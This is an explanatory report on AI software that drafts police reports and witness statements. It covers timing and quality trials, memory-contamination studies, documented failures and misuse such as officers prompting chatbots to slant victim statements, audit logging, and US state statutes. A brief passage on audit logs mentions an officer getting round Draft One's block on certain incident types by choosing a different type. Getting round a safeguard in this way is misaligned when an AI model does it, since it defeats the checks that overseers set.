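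Share of reports with a surviving error = share of faulty drafts × share officers miss × share supervisors miss = 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.02

| Assumed situation | Faulty drafts per 100 | Officers catch | Supervisors catch | Errors filed per 100 | Errors filed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 80% | 50% | 2 | 104 |
| Officers skim | 20 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 260 |
| Supervisors never see the footage | 20 | 80% | 10% | 3.6 | 187 |
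| Better software, more trusting officers | 5 | 20% | 50% | 2 | 104 |

The last row matters most to a department that is waiting for the technology to improve. It shows that if the software makes a quarter as many errors but officers stop looking for them, just as many errors reach the file.

The multiplication probably underestimates how many errors get through, because it treats the two checks as independent. The errors an officer misses are mostly plausible ones, which are also the hardest for a sergeant to spot. Reports that officers write unaided contain errors too, so a department should compare the totals for both kinds of report before blaming the software for all 104.

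### Whether it saves time

Departments accept this risk mainly because they expect to save time. When Axon launched Draft One, Sergeant Robert Younger of Fort Collins said that his agency's report-writing time had dropped 82%, Police Magazine reported. The department later found that a report took 8 minutes with the software and 23 without, a saving of about 65%, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Officers in Campbell estimated that they saved about 50 hours in a month. In Heber City, Utah, a sergeant named Keel estimated that he saved six to eight hours a week, Futurism reported, but a mock traffic stop staged there to demonstrate the tool produced a report that needed many corrections.

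The best evidence, a randomized trial reported in *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), points the other way. The researchers ran it with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, in the spring of 2024, when Draft One used OpenAI's GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One after a 17-minute training video and 43 to write reports as usual. They then used the department's records system to measure the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

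In the main analysis, the AI group was about 30 minutes faster per report, but the standard error was about 40 minutes, so the estimate is nearly useless. Some reports took extremely long, perhaps because officers left them open, and these outweighed the rest. Two other analyses are more informative. Without the longest 5% of reports, the AI group took about 3 minutes more, on reports that averaged 47 minutes, and the standard error implies a range from roughly 4 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost. An analysis of percentage differences gives a range from about 20% faster to 20% slower. The researchers had not registered these two analyses in advance, but a comparison they had registered, covering 6,084 reports over a year, also found no significant saving.

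Those ranges are consistent with a modest benefit but not with an 82% cut. The results may conflict partly because the two places timed different things. The Manchester timing covered the whole report, including separate entries for every person and piece of property, and Draft One did not do most of that work. Officers there may also have already been using templates for common calls. If Fort Collins timed only the narrative, both results could be accurate. Unless use of the software is randomly assigned, officers may also choose it for easy calls, which would make it look fast in a department's own figures.

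The trial covered one department. New commanders took over each shift as the trial began, a police shooting disrupted the final week, and the officers were new to the software. The results cannot establish how the 2026 product performs with people who have used it for a year.

Officers' impressions are a poor measure of whether the software saves time. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial, and 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the trial, warns chiefs on the RTI podcast to expect staff to love the tool even when time records show no change.

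Manchester decided not to buy. Adams says the department had about $2.5 million a year left after payroll. Axon quoted more than $500,000 for the full package, and Draft One alone would have taken about 11% of the remaining money. Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped the tool after trying it. EFF reports that officers there spent much of the time they had saved reviewing the drafts, and they had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud.

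The closest parallel outside policing is software that drafts doctors' notes from recorded consultations. In a research summary that the ACLU quotes, Adams cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues that found a saving of about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patients. This benefit is real but small compared with the claims made for police reports.

### Whether the reports are better

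Departments could still justify the software if it produced better reports. Axon's evidence for this is the double-blind comparison in which Draft One reports scored higher on terminology and coherence. A fuller account, Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, shows that the 113 paired scores came from only 59 narratives of each kind, each rated by two experts. Axon took the narratives from customers' stored files, so the two sets described different incidents and probably came from different officers. Axon also excluded reports over 1,200 words, which tend to come from complicated cases.

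Axon counted how often each narrative used very active words for what a suspect did, such as "run" instead of "walk." The Draft One narratives averaged 0.76 on this measure, and the officers' narratives averaged 1.9. Axon suggests that milder wording may better protect the presumption of innocence. That may be true, but if the man in gray did run, "run" is the right word. The experts did not rate the narratives for accuracy.

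Axon (2024) also compared 382 examples by race and found no significant differences in completeness, consistency or severity of wording. This is useful evidence against one kind of bias in the drafting. The comparison would not reveal whether transcription errors were more common for Black speakers, because a narrative can be complete, consistent and mildly worded even if it is based on an inaccurate transcript.

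The independent test of quality used reports from the Manchester trial, so it also concerns the 2024 version. Adams et al. recruited 92 reviewers ranked sergeant or above, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. They completed 354 evaluations of 80 reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One. The study was triple-blind, and the reviewers did not know which reports involved AI.

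Reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. Overall quality scores did not differ reliably between the two kinds of report, but the AI-assisted reports scored significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams describes this gap as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Reviewers nevertheless approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

The accuracy result deserves some caution. Of the six aspects of quality the researchers tested, only accuracy differed significantly, which can happen by chance when there are several tests. The AI reports were rated worse on all six, and the researchers calculate that this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the six ratings as independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several at once. The ratings also measure how accurate a report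 seemed, not whether it matched the video.

The approval figures are more troubling for anyone who relies on supervisors as a safeguard. The reviewers were strict and would have sent back more than three quarters of everything they read. They noticed that the AI reports were less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from a transcript, but approved them as often as the others. The Manchester supervisors surveyed by Boehme and colleagues, who had not read the reports blind, thought that AI assistance had noticeably improved quality and completeness. Smoother prose may have impressed them, or they may have expected an improvement.

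### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

The main British evaluation concerns a different tool, ADA, which drafts statements for witnesses rather than officers to sign. Hertfordshire Constabulary, a force north of London, interviews some victims of domestic abuse by video call. ADA transcribes the call and takes two or three minutes to draft a witness statement, a risk assessment and a handover summary. The officer checks the statement and agrees a final version with the witness, who signs it electronically. ADA also shows some of the material behind its output, including the points prosecutors will have to prove, which gives the officer something specific to check.

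Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied version 1 for the Open University in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*. They interviewed users, analyzed the language of the statements and examined performance data. Spelling and grammar were good once the developers had dealt with early problems, but the statements set out the context and story of a particular incident poorly. They also contained small errors and omissions, some of them hallucinations. Their style was mostly academic, with words that witnesses do not normally use.

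That last fault matters because an English witness statement should be in the witness's own words. The evaluation found that ADA helped officers who struggled with writing, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it.

Extra quality checks offset some of the productivity gains. In the summary that the ACLU quotes, Adams cites an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident from the same evaluation. The evaluation was an early pilot without random assignment, and when it ended the developers had a completely revised version 2 ready for trial. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected version 2 to do better, but their figures do not cover it.

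### Remembering the draft

Even if an officer checks a draft perfectly for factual errors, reading it can change her memory of the event. Memory is partly reconstruction, and people absorb details they come across later into their recollections. If she reads the software's account before recording her own, she may later remember that account instead of what she saw. If she reads that the man in gray pushed first, for example, she may come to picture him doing it.

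An officer who signs the acknowledgment confirms that the report matches her recollection. If the draft has shaped that recollection, the two will match, so the acknowledgment cannot reveal the draft's influence.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. The report was accurate for some participants and contained false details for others. The false details impaired participants' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially among those who identified strongly with the police. Two precautions, actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage, greatly reduced these effects. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated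 Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same team described the protection as partial.

Those participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was present at one may resist false details better. But she may also handle a dozen calls that week, and the trial may come a year later.

Witnesses have a similar weakness. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write statements with help from GPT. Half of the conditions used the ordinary model, and the other half used a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. People who used the ordinary model judged the intruder more harshly an hour later. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the video better matched how much they actually remembered. The study is small and had no group that wrote without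 AI, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is itself harmful. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2024) that did include groups without AI. Witnesses interviewed by a generative chatbot reported more false memories than those who answered no questions or filled in a survey.

Reviewing a draft instead of writing one can also weaken an officer's memory of the event, even when the draft is correct. Adams, who taught report writing to officers, argues that people remember what they write because writing makes them think it through. Former colleagues still call him about old incidents, and he has no memory of some where he was present but wrote nothing. An officer who has only approved a draft may likewise not remember the event when she testifies. Better software would make the draft more accurate, but she still wouldn't have put the event into words herself.

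### Writing first

The usual remedy is for the officer to record her own account before she sees the draft. Adams suggests that she start with an outline, rough notes or a spoken version, let the model turn it into clear prose, and then read and edit every sentence.

Draft One does not fully provide this. Officers can dictate or type details before the software generates a draft, but it first shows them questions drawn from the transcript, which may prompt an officer's memory before she has used it. The model then mixes her notes into the narrative. Axon does not store the notes, and the audit trail records only that she supplied some, so nobody can later separate what she remembered from what the microphone picked up.

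She could avoid this problem by speaking to her body-worn camera before she leaves the shop: "The clerk pointed at the man in gray. I didn't see who pushed first." Axon recommends narrating at the end of a call to improve drafts. The narration would also preserve her recollection in a time-stamped recording that the department already keeps.

The obvious objection is that an officer who writes a full account first leaves the software little time to save, and the Manchester trial found no time savings even without that step. Dictating for a minute takes less time but captures less.

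Some departments also see the draft's influence on memory as a benefit. The City of Boulder tells residents that drafts can give officers details they may have forgotten. That is a fair point, since a recording may well be right where an officer is wrong, as with the car color that the Oklahoma City sergeant did not remember hearing. But an officer who writes her own account first can still read the draft afterward and add the forgotten detail, noting that it came from the video.

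Another objection is that the two accounts will sometimes disagree, and a defense lawyer will ask about every difference. Honest recollections differ from recordings, so these questions will hurt some truthful officers. But with only one account, no one could tell whose memory it contains. The last difficulty is that an early account can itself be mistaken, and writing it down may fix the mistake in the officer's mind. I have no comparable answer to that.

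None of these experiments tested writing first. The case for it rests on what is generally known about memory and on the likelihood that a short dictation does little harm. The ACLU goes further and calls memory contamination unsolvable even in theory. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the decision to each department but wants it made before the department starts using the software.

### Testing a tool before adopting it

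A department that judges a pilot by asking officers whether they liked it will probably buy the product. Quinn and Adams recommend deciding before the pilot what the tool is for and what result would lead the department to drop it. A department that wants to cut overtime can check payroll records, and one whose sergeants reject too many reports can count rejections. Adams advises repeating the measurement after six months, a year and two years, and using an outside evaluator where possible. Quinn adds that prosecutors should take part from the start, since some refuse AI-assisted reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, refuses them.

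The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with a few officers and low-risk reports, such as traffic incidents, and expanding only after each stage has gone well. It also recommends training officers to recognize the kinds of mistakes AI makes. Officers already know how their colleagues get things wrong, but they need practice questioning sentences that are well written and may still be false.

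England and Wales have moved the testing to a national body. In June 2026 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) launched PoliceAI, a center with £75 million over three years and about 50 staff, to test and roll out tools for all 43 forces. That summer forces were also told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

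The only satisfactory test of accuracy is to compare finished reports with the footage. Boulder tried a monthly audit of this kind, while Oklahoma City compared AI-assisted reports with ones officers wrote themselves. A useful audit would do both, because the errors in officer-written reports provide a baseline for judging the AI-assisted ones.

The sample also has to be large enough. If 2% of reports contain a surviving error, as in the example above, a random sample of 50 will contain none about 36% of the time (0.98 to the 50th power). With 150 reports, the chance of finding none falls to about 5%. A small department may need several months to collect that many, and finding no errors in the first 50 is not a good enough reason to extend the software to felonies.

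The department could measure its officers' attention separately by planting realistic errors, such as a dropped "not" or a remark attributed to the wrong person, and counting how many they catch. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and block the report until all of them were removed, or the test would put false statements into real cases.

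## Documented failures in policing

Few departments publish audits that compare finished reports with the footage, so the public learns about failures from officers' anecdotes, a prosecutors' memo, two court rulings and press reports of investigations. In some incidents, someone caught the software's mistake in review. In others, the officer missed the mistake and it ended up in a case. In the rest, the problem was the user's request, and the software did roughly what it was asked.

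Comparing the report with the recording will expose a software mistake, even one the officer missed. The same comparison may show nothing wrong with a steered draft, because every fact in it can be true, so a lawyer needs the prompt to find evidence of steering.

### Mistakes that somebody caught

The best-known incident happened in Heber City, Utah, where police were testing report-drafting software in late 2025. Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background of a recording, and the software included its plot in the report, writing that an officer had turned into a frog. According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which recalls the incident, a person caught the mistake before anyone submitted the report, so it did not affect any defendant.

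An ordinary error put the film's dialogue into the transcript as if someone at the scene had spoken it. The same thing happened to the dispatcher's description of a man with a knife in the corner-shop example. The mistake was easy to spot because the result was absurd. If the film had been a crime drama, the same fault could have put a gun or a confession into the report, and a tired officer might have missed it.

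Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, reported more routine errors in names and license plates. Speech recognition can use surrounding words to interpret unclear audio, but those words don't show which letters are on a plate, and B, D, E, P and T sound alike. These mistakes are fairly easy to catch because officers can check names against driver's licenses and plates against registration records. If they don't, the report may identify the wrong car. No defendant is publicly known to have been harmed by the Lafayette errors.

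In an Australian test reported in October 2026, the draft contained a more dangerous mistake, including threats that the woman had denied. The microphone may have picked up an officer's question that contained the words of an accusation, such as "Did he threaten to hurt you?", but missed a quiet "no" or a shake of the head in reply. A threat can be an offense in itself, and it can affect whether a court grants bail or a protection order. No defendant faced the false account because this was a test, but a supervisor reading it would have had no reason to question the threats, since people who call the police often do report them.

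In a fourth case, from the Hertfordshire pilot, the software invented a description of a woman as having average height and brown hair. Most of the four failures came to light during trials of the software, when people were looking for faults. Officers who have used it for a year probably check its output less carefully.

### A mistake that reached prosecutors

In September 2024, King County's prosecutors explained to police chiefs why they would not accept AI-assisted narratives, citing as an example an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who was not at the scene.

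Unlike the frog error, this mistake was in a report that the responsible officer had apparently finished. Prosecutors found it, and they have not publicly identified the case or said whether the report affected a defendant. They also haven't explained how the name got in. It could have come from someone saying a colleague's name over the radio, or from a remark such as "Ramirez will want to see this."

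When a report lists an officer who was not there, the defense may ask for that officer's body-camera footage and notes, and prosecutors then have to explain why there are none. If the error comes out at trial instead, the officer who signed the report has to admit under oath that she approved a false statement about who was there. Jurors may then doubt the true parts of her account.

The clearest British example of an undetected software error comes from outside criminal cases. In 2025 West Midlands Police gave a safety committee an intelligence report on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the committee barred them from a match in Birmingham. The report mentioned a match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable at first told members of Parliament that the error came from a Google search, then corrected this in a letter in January 2026, saying that it came from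 Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Even after outsiders had found the false statement, the chief constable did not know that an AI assistant had produced it.

### A narrative from one sentence and some pictures

In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on the force that immigration agents had used against protesters and journalists. In a footnote she described body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT several images and a brief sentence about an encounter and asked it to write a narrative for a report. She wrote that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why the reports did not match the footage.

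The agent is not known to have asked for a particular slant, but he asked for a full account and supplied almost none of the facts, so the software had to invent the rest or base it on what such reports usually contain. American courts judge force largely by what a reasonable officer would have done with the facts known at that moment. Neither a photograph nor a language model can show what the agent knew or feared. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the Manchester trial, told the Associated Press that this way of using the software was "the worst of all worlds."

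The footnote arose in a civil lawsuit, so no one's conviction depended on the narrative. The judge found the problem only because the agent's camera recorded him making the request. If he had written the prompt later at a desk, there would have been no video of it.

### A victim's statement designed to make a judge weep

The most fully documented example of steering is a British case, *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided on September 22, 2026. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer used Copilot to prepare a victim personal statement. In England and Wales, this is the victim's own account of how a crime affected them, which a judge can consider when sentencing.

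The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for the most impactful statement possible. He quoted the sentencing guideline and asked that the statement meet "the higher harm category," which would generally mean a longer sentence. He also said that he wanted Gibson to get as long a sentence as possible and that the statement should move a judge to tears.

Jerome Gibson received 44 months in prison after pleading guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two counts of criminal damage. The prosecution relied on the statement at his sentencing hearing. The judge apparently recognized it as rhetoric and used only two facts from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. Gibson sought to appeal, citing the use of AI as one of his grounds. The Court of Appeal called the officer's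 conduct "deplorable" but rejected that ground because it was satisfied that both facts came from the interview and that the statement had not lengthened the sentence.

The officer is off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases. Dolan and Hill do not name his force, so it is unclear whether he is the Derbyshire detective discussed below.

Dolan and Hill argue that AI was only the means, and that the real wrong was the officer's corruption of the evidence. They have a good case. English police officers have long written statements for witnesses, which is proper as long as the contents are the witness's own account and she adopts them as true. A skilled writer in the police could have produced a highly emotional statement for Gibson's victim by hand. Still, the software gave the officer polished advocacy for a few lines of typing, and an officer could repeat that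 in every case. It also left a written record of his purpose, which an officer writing by hand would probably have kept to himself.

One proposal is to change the declaration of truth so that the signer confirms that AI did not produce the statement, or discloses that it did. This could help when the signer used the software, but a victim who signs a statement prepared by an officer may not know whether the officer used AI.

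### The Derbyshire investigations

In June 2026, Derbyshire Police in England confirmed that it was criminally investigating one of its officers for allegedly using AI systems "to create evidential material in a number of cases," according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). He is suspected of perverting the course of justice, the English crime of interfering with the work of the courts. The force did not name him or describe the alleged misconduct in detail.

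Irish Legal News' *England: Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence* cites unnamed sources who allege that the detective used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. They say he prompted it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said he used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes he thought were justified. He had worked on several rape investigations and other crimes.

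The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, is reviewing an undisclosed number of rape convictions and has contacted defense lawyers and the courts about the affected cases. On October 22, Cedar News' *Angleterre : enquête sur un policier et des preuves par IA* (2026) reported that the criminal investigation was still open and cited an October 13 Financial Times report that the officer was suspended. Neither that article nor Irish Legal News reports a charge against him or an overturned conviction.

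If the allegations are true, the effect on each defendant will depend on the type of document. A victim's impact statement affects the sentence and would not normally help a jury decide guilt. A case summary can influence a prosecutor's decision to charge, but the jury then hears from the witnesses directly. A slanted witness statement would be more serious, particularly if the defense had accepted it in place of live testimony. The force's phrase "evidential material" could cover all three. The reviewers will presumably have to check disputed passages against an interview recording, as the Court of Appeal did with the balaclava. If no recording survives, the victim may have to give their account again.

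In a separate inquiry, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, began investigating a senior Derbyshire detective in August 2026. The force had reviewed the officer's AI use and referred the matter in June. TechSpot, citing the BBC, reports that the officer allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The IOPC has served a gross misconduct notice, which tells an officer what the allegation is and how serious it would be if proved. It has made no finding.

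The allegation about justifying decisions concerns a different kind of record, the log in which senior detectives in England note their main decisions and the reasons for them. The defense may use this log to ask why the police pursued one suspect and dropped another. If software supplied the reasons, the log no longer shows what the detective was thinking. *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, a brief web summary, describes the officer as a detective chief inspector and the matter as distinct from the June criminal case. The source is thin and leaves some doubt about whether the two inquiries concern different people.

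Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarizing information, but prohibited officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. Crime reports consist almost entirely of operational and personal data, so an officer would find it hard to draft a useful one under that rule. This would not excuse anyone who asked for a slanted statement, but it suggests that a force should expect people to break the rule in ordinary use, which makes serious misuse harder to detect.

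### Why PoliceAI asked forces to pause

PoliceAI, the new national center for testing police AI, had barely opened when its head, Alex Murray, asked some forces to stop using AI to prepare court documents while the center developed safeguards. Irish Legal News describes this as a request to some chief constables, who run their own forces in England and Wales, although some headlines suggested a nationwide order.

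On June 8, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) attributed the pause in police use of AI in court cases to concerns about accuracy. Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases*, adds a concern about provenance. A court needs to know where a statement's words came from, and a commercial chatbot may blend a witness's words, an officer's instructions and unsupported text generated by the model without marking which is which.

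News of the Derbyshire criminal investigation appeared a few days after the IBTimes UK article. The force says it told PoliceAI about the investigation but does not say exactly when, so it is unclear from the public record whether the case helped prompt the pause.

Pausing AI drafting of court documents first makes sense, because a witness signs a statement under a declaration of truth and may face questions about it months later, whereas an officer can correct an internal summary when she spots a mistake. However, a broad pause can also stop the use of purpose-built tools such as Hertfordshire's ADA.

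The pause also addresses honest mistakes better than misconduct. An officer who wants a statement to make a judge weep has already ignored the rules on how to take one, and could ignore the pause too. To catch such an officer, a force would have to examine prompts or compare a sample of statements with the interviews.

### How many failures are known

In four of the incidents above (Heber City, Lafayette, Australia and Hertfordshire), somebody caught the software's mistake during a test or review. Lafayette involved several errors but counts as one incident. Only one mistake, the reference to an absent officer in King County, is publicly known to have reached prosecutors in a finished report. The West Midlands match is a similar case outside the criminal courts. Two courts, one in Chicago and one in *Gibson*, have described people misusing a chatbot. The two Derbyshire inquiries concern unproven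 allegations and may overlap with each other or with *Gibson*.

These numbers are better evidence of how failures come to light than of how often they happen. Police officers told the frog story themselves because it was funny and their review had caught the error. An officer who steers the AI can leave a prompt behind, which gives investigators a suspect and an offense. A mistake that reaches a case has already got past the people who were supposed to catch it, and it usually looks like something an officer would write. Most defendants plead guilty, so often nobody looks for such mistakes. If a defense lawyer does find one, the obvious explanation is that the officer misremembered, and where the department has turned off its AI disclosures, the lawyer may never learn that the AI could have caused it.

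Draft One had contributed to 100,000 reports by April 2025. If even one in 1,000 of them, an assumed rate, contained an uncorrected error that mattered, there would be 100 such reports. A single known example therefore cannot support a claim that the problem is rare.

Official records add little. In response to a request, Dorset Police, a force on England's south coast, reported no disciplinary cases over AI misuse between January 2023 and May 2026. That covers one force out of 43 and counts only disciplinary proceedings, so it would not include an honest officer who signed a faulty draft.

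Incident databases depend on what becomes public. OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes the Derbyshire case as the first known British case of its kind. The entry is labelled as AI-generated. Its summary correctly describes an allegation, but the explanation below it presents the fabrication as fact.

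The worst outcomes are plausibly uncommon. Defense lawyers and civil liberties groups have been looking since 2024 for a wrongful conviction caused by an AI-drafted report, and one would make headlines. They have not produced a clear example, which is some evidence that such cases are not numerous. It is much weaker evidence about smaller errors, such as an omitted "I think" or a remark attributed to the wrong person, which might lead a defendant to accept a plea deal they would otherwise have refused.

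## Keeping and disclosing the recording, draft and edits

Suppose the corner-shop clerk said "It was him, I think," and the signed report leaves out the "I think." The speech recognizer may have missed the words, the language model may have dropped them, or the officer may have cut them. A lawyer can find out which only if the department kept the versions made between the recording and the signed report. Whether it did depends on the software, the department's settings and, in a few places, a statute.

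### What a complete log would hold

Chain of custody for a machine-drafted report has to cover the text as well as the recording. A complete log would include the original recording and its hash, the transcript, the names, versions and settings of the software used, the first draft, every edit with its author and time, and the signed report.

The table shows an invented log for the corner-shop arrest. In this version, the recognizer transcribed the clerk's "He shoved him first" as "He shoved in first," and the officer noticed. The last column shows what Draft One stores, according to Axon's May 2026 guide and audit logs that EFF obtained from police departments.

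| Time | Log entry | Dispute it would settle | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:14 p.m. | Camera uploads a 23-minute recording with hash value 7c1e… | Whether the video in court is the one from the shop | Yes, the recording |
| 9:19 | Recognizer, version 4.2, writes "He shoved in first" | Whether the mistake began in the transcript or in the narrative | The transcript, but the guide lists no version |
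| 9:40 | Officer requests a draft: public disorder, misdemeanor, arrest made | What she told the software about the incident | Yes |
| 9:41 | Officer types "clerk pointed at man in gray" | Which facts came from her memory | Only that she added something |
| 9:42 | Language model, version 7, produces the first draft | What the software wrote | Only if the department turns this on, and without a version |
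| 9:47 | Officer plays the footage from 6:10 to 6:25 | Whether she checked the clerk's words | That she opened the file |
| 9:48 | Officer changes "shoved in" to "shoved him" | Who changed the sentence, and when | No |
| 9:58 | Officer signs the acknowledgment | What she certified | Yes, with the full wording |
| 10:30 | Sergeant approves the report without opening the footage | Whether anyone made a second check | Depends on the records system |

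Suppose the defense compares the transcript with the signed report and accuses the officer of inventing a shove. The accusation looks strong from those two documents alone, because the machine transcribed an argument about a line and her report describes an assault. But the entries at 9:47 and 9:48 show that she played the clip and corrected a mishearing, and the jury can check her correction by playing the same fifteen seconds.

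The 9:41 log entry is about the pointing arm. The software works from sound, so a defense lawyer could fairly ask how a gesture got into the report. If the log holds the officer's typed note, it shows that she described the gesture before she read the draft. Without the note, nobody can rule out that she added it weeks later.

If a department saved only the first draft and the signed report, a lawyer could compare them to see what changed, but not who changed it. This hardly matters if the officer worked alone, but if the sergeant sent the report back with a comment such as "need to establish who started it," the order of the comments and edits matters a great deal, because the officer might have revised the report after rewatching the video or to satisfy the sergeant.

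The log should include the software versions because nobody can recreate a first draft later. A defense expert could run the same footage through Draft One a year after the arrest, but by then Axon may have changed the model or its instructions, and the officer's typed notes would be missing. The new draft might be useful for testing the product, but it would not show what the officer originally read.

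Some of the most useful log entries concern settings. Draft One blocks felonies and incidents with an arrest unless an administrator changes the default, and Axon's system logs the change, so the defense can find out when the department began allowing the tool for arrests. The log also shows when an officer chose a blocked incident type, was refused, and then picked a different type to get a draft. By default, people in a new user role can read transcripts but not play the video, so an officer in such a role could draft a report from footage she could not watch.

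### What a hash value proves

SHA-256, a common method of computing a hash value, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The result for the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the first letter changes that to 185f8db3. Altering a single frame of a 23-minute video would change the value just as completely.

The evidence system should compute the recording's hash value when the file arrives and store it in the log. Before trial, either side can compute the value again from its own copy. If the two values match, the copy is identical to the file that arrived, and a witness or a written certificate can be used to establish this in court.

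A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, because a prosecutor's office that trims the video, blurs a child's face or converts it to another format creates a new file with a new hash value. The log should list each derived copy, who made it, and which original it came from. Otherwise an ordinary redaction will look like a break in the chain of custody.

Matching hash values show that nobody changed the file after the system computed the first value, but not that the camera was running when the incident began. A transcript with matching values is unchanged, but it may still contain its original errors. If one administrator can replace both the file and the stored value, a match proves little, so the values should be stored where the people handling the files can't edit them.

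### What Draft One threw away

In July 2025 EFF reported that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. Officers edited the text in a browser window and copied it into their reports, and the draft was deleted when they closed the window.

Axon designed Draft One not to keep its drafts. At a recorded roundtable, its senior product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors, and that customers therefore did not have to worry about extra copies. Another Axon representative, from the division that sells to prosecutors, defended the design by saying that an officer who writes in a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processor draft records one person's thinking, while Draft One's output comes from the company's software and the final report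 from the officer, so the two should count as separate records.

The audit logs that EFF obtained recorded three kinds of events: an officer requesting a draft, signing the acknowledgment, or changing a setting. One log, from the police in Bishop, California, shows an officer requesting a draft and signing on the same day in February 2025. This establishes little more than that software was involved.

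Even finding the AI-assisted reports was hard. Lafayette's police told EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County sheriff's staff searched for the words "Draft One," which officers had to leave at the foot of each report, and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request from a Politico reporter, Axon said that it tracked the reports internally, and it exported the data for them.

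Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated a month before EFF's report, describes a data-sharing program in which a language model compares Draft One's draft with the submitted report and summarizes the officer's edits. Axon's customers could not make this comparison themselves. Agencies can withdraw from the program. The software removes names and other identifying details, so the summaries would not help in a particular case. Across thousands of reports, though, they could help answer defense lawyers' and prosecutors' questions about how often officers have to correct the tool and what they correct.

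### What Draft One can keep now

In December 2025 Axon, citing new legislation, began letting American departments save the original draft. An administrator can search for saved drafts by officer or by recording and download them as plain text files. Axon labels the saved copy as AI-generated. The system logs when someone downloads or deletes a draft and when an administrator changes the retention settings.

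This setting removes EFF's main objection only for departments that turn it on. It is off by default because, Axon says, departments should update their policies first. It is not available outside the United States. It saves the draft from before the officer inserted it into her report, but none of her edits. Axon does not explain which version is saved when an officer asks for a shorter draft or adds details and generates again, so a department should test this before promising a court that the saved file is the draft she read.

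Even a careful department could lose a draft through automatic deletion. An administrator can choose to delete drafts on the same schedule as the footage, but Axon warns departments against this if they must keep reports longer than video. When a court expunges a report, Axon's own records software deletes the drafts along with it. If a court seals part of a record and someone redacts the narrative, the software deletes the whole draft, so the department has to download a copy beforehand to keep it.

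In its July release notes, Axon (2026) announced a single page for audit events that administrators previously had to look up in separate trails.

### California's and Utah's statutes

Utah acted first, when its legislature passed *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180, which took effect on May 7, 2025. The law requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record written wholly or partly by generative AI, and the record's author must certify that they read and reviewed it for accuracy. Each agency must also have a policy that tells employees which AI tools they may use, and for what.

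Until October 2025, no other state required police to disclose that they had used an AI assistant, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. California then enacted SB 524, which goes further. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), adds section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. Each AI-assisted report must name the program and state that "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer's signature verifies that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report.

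| | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | May 7, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Tools covered | Any generative AI | AI that drafts from car or body cameras, or from an officer's dictation |
| Label | Disclaimer in the report | Set wording plus the name of each program, on every page or in the text |
| Officer's signature | Has read and reviewed for accuracy | Has reviewed; facts are true and correct |
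| First draft | No duty to keep it | Keep as long as the report |
| Later edits | No duty to keep them | No duty to keep them |
| Audit trail | None | Who used the AI, and which footage |
| Limits on the vendor | None | May not sell or share the agency's data, with exceptions |
| Remedy for the defense | None in the text | None in the text |

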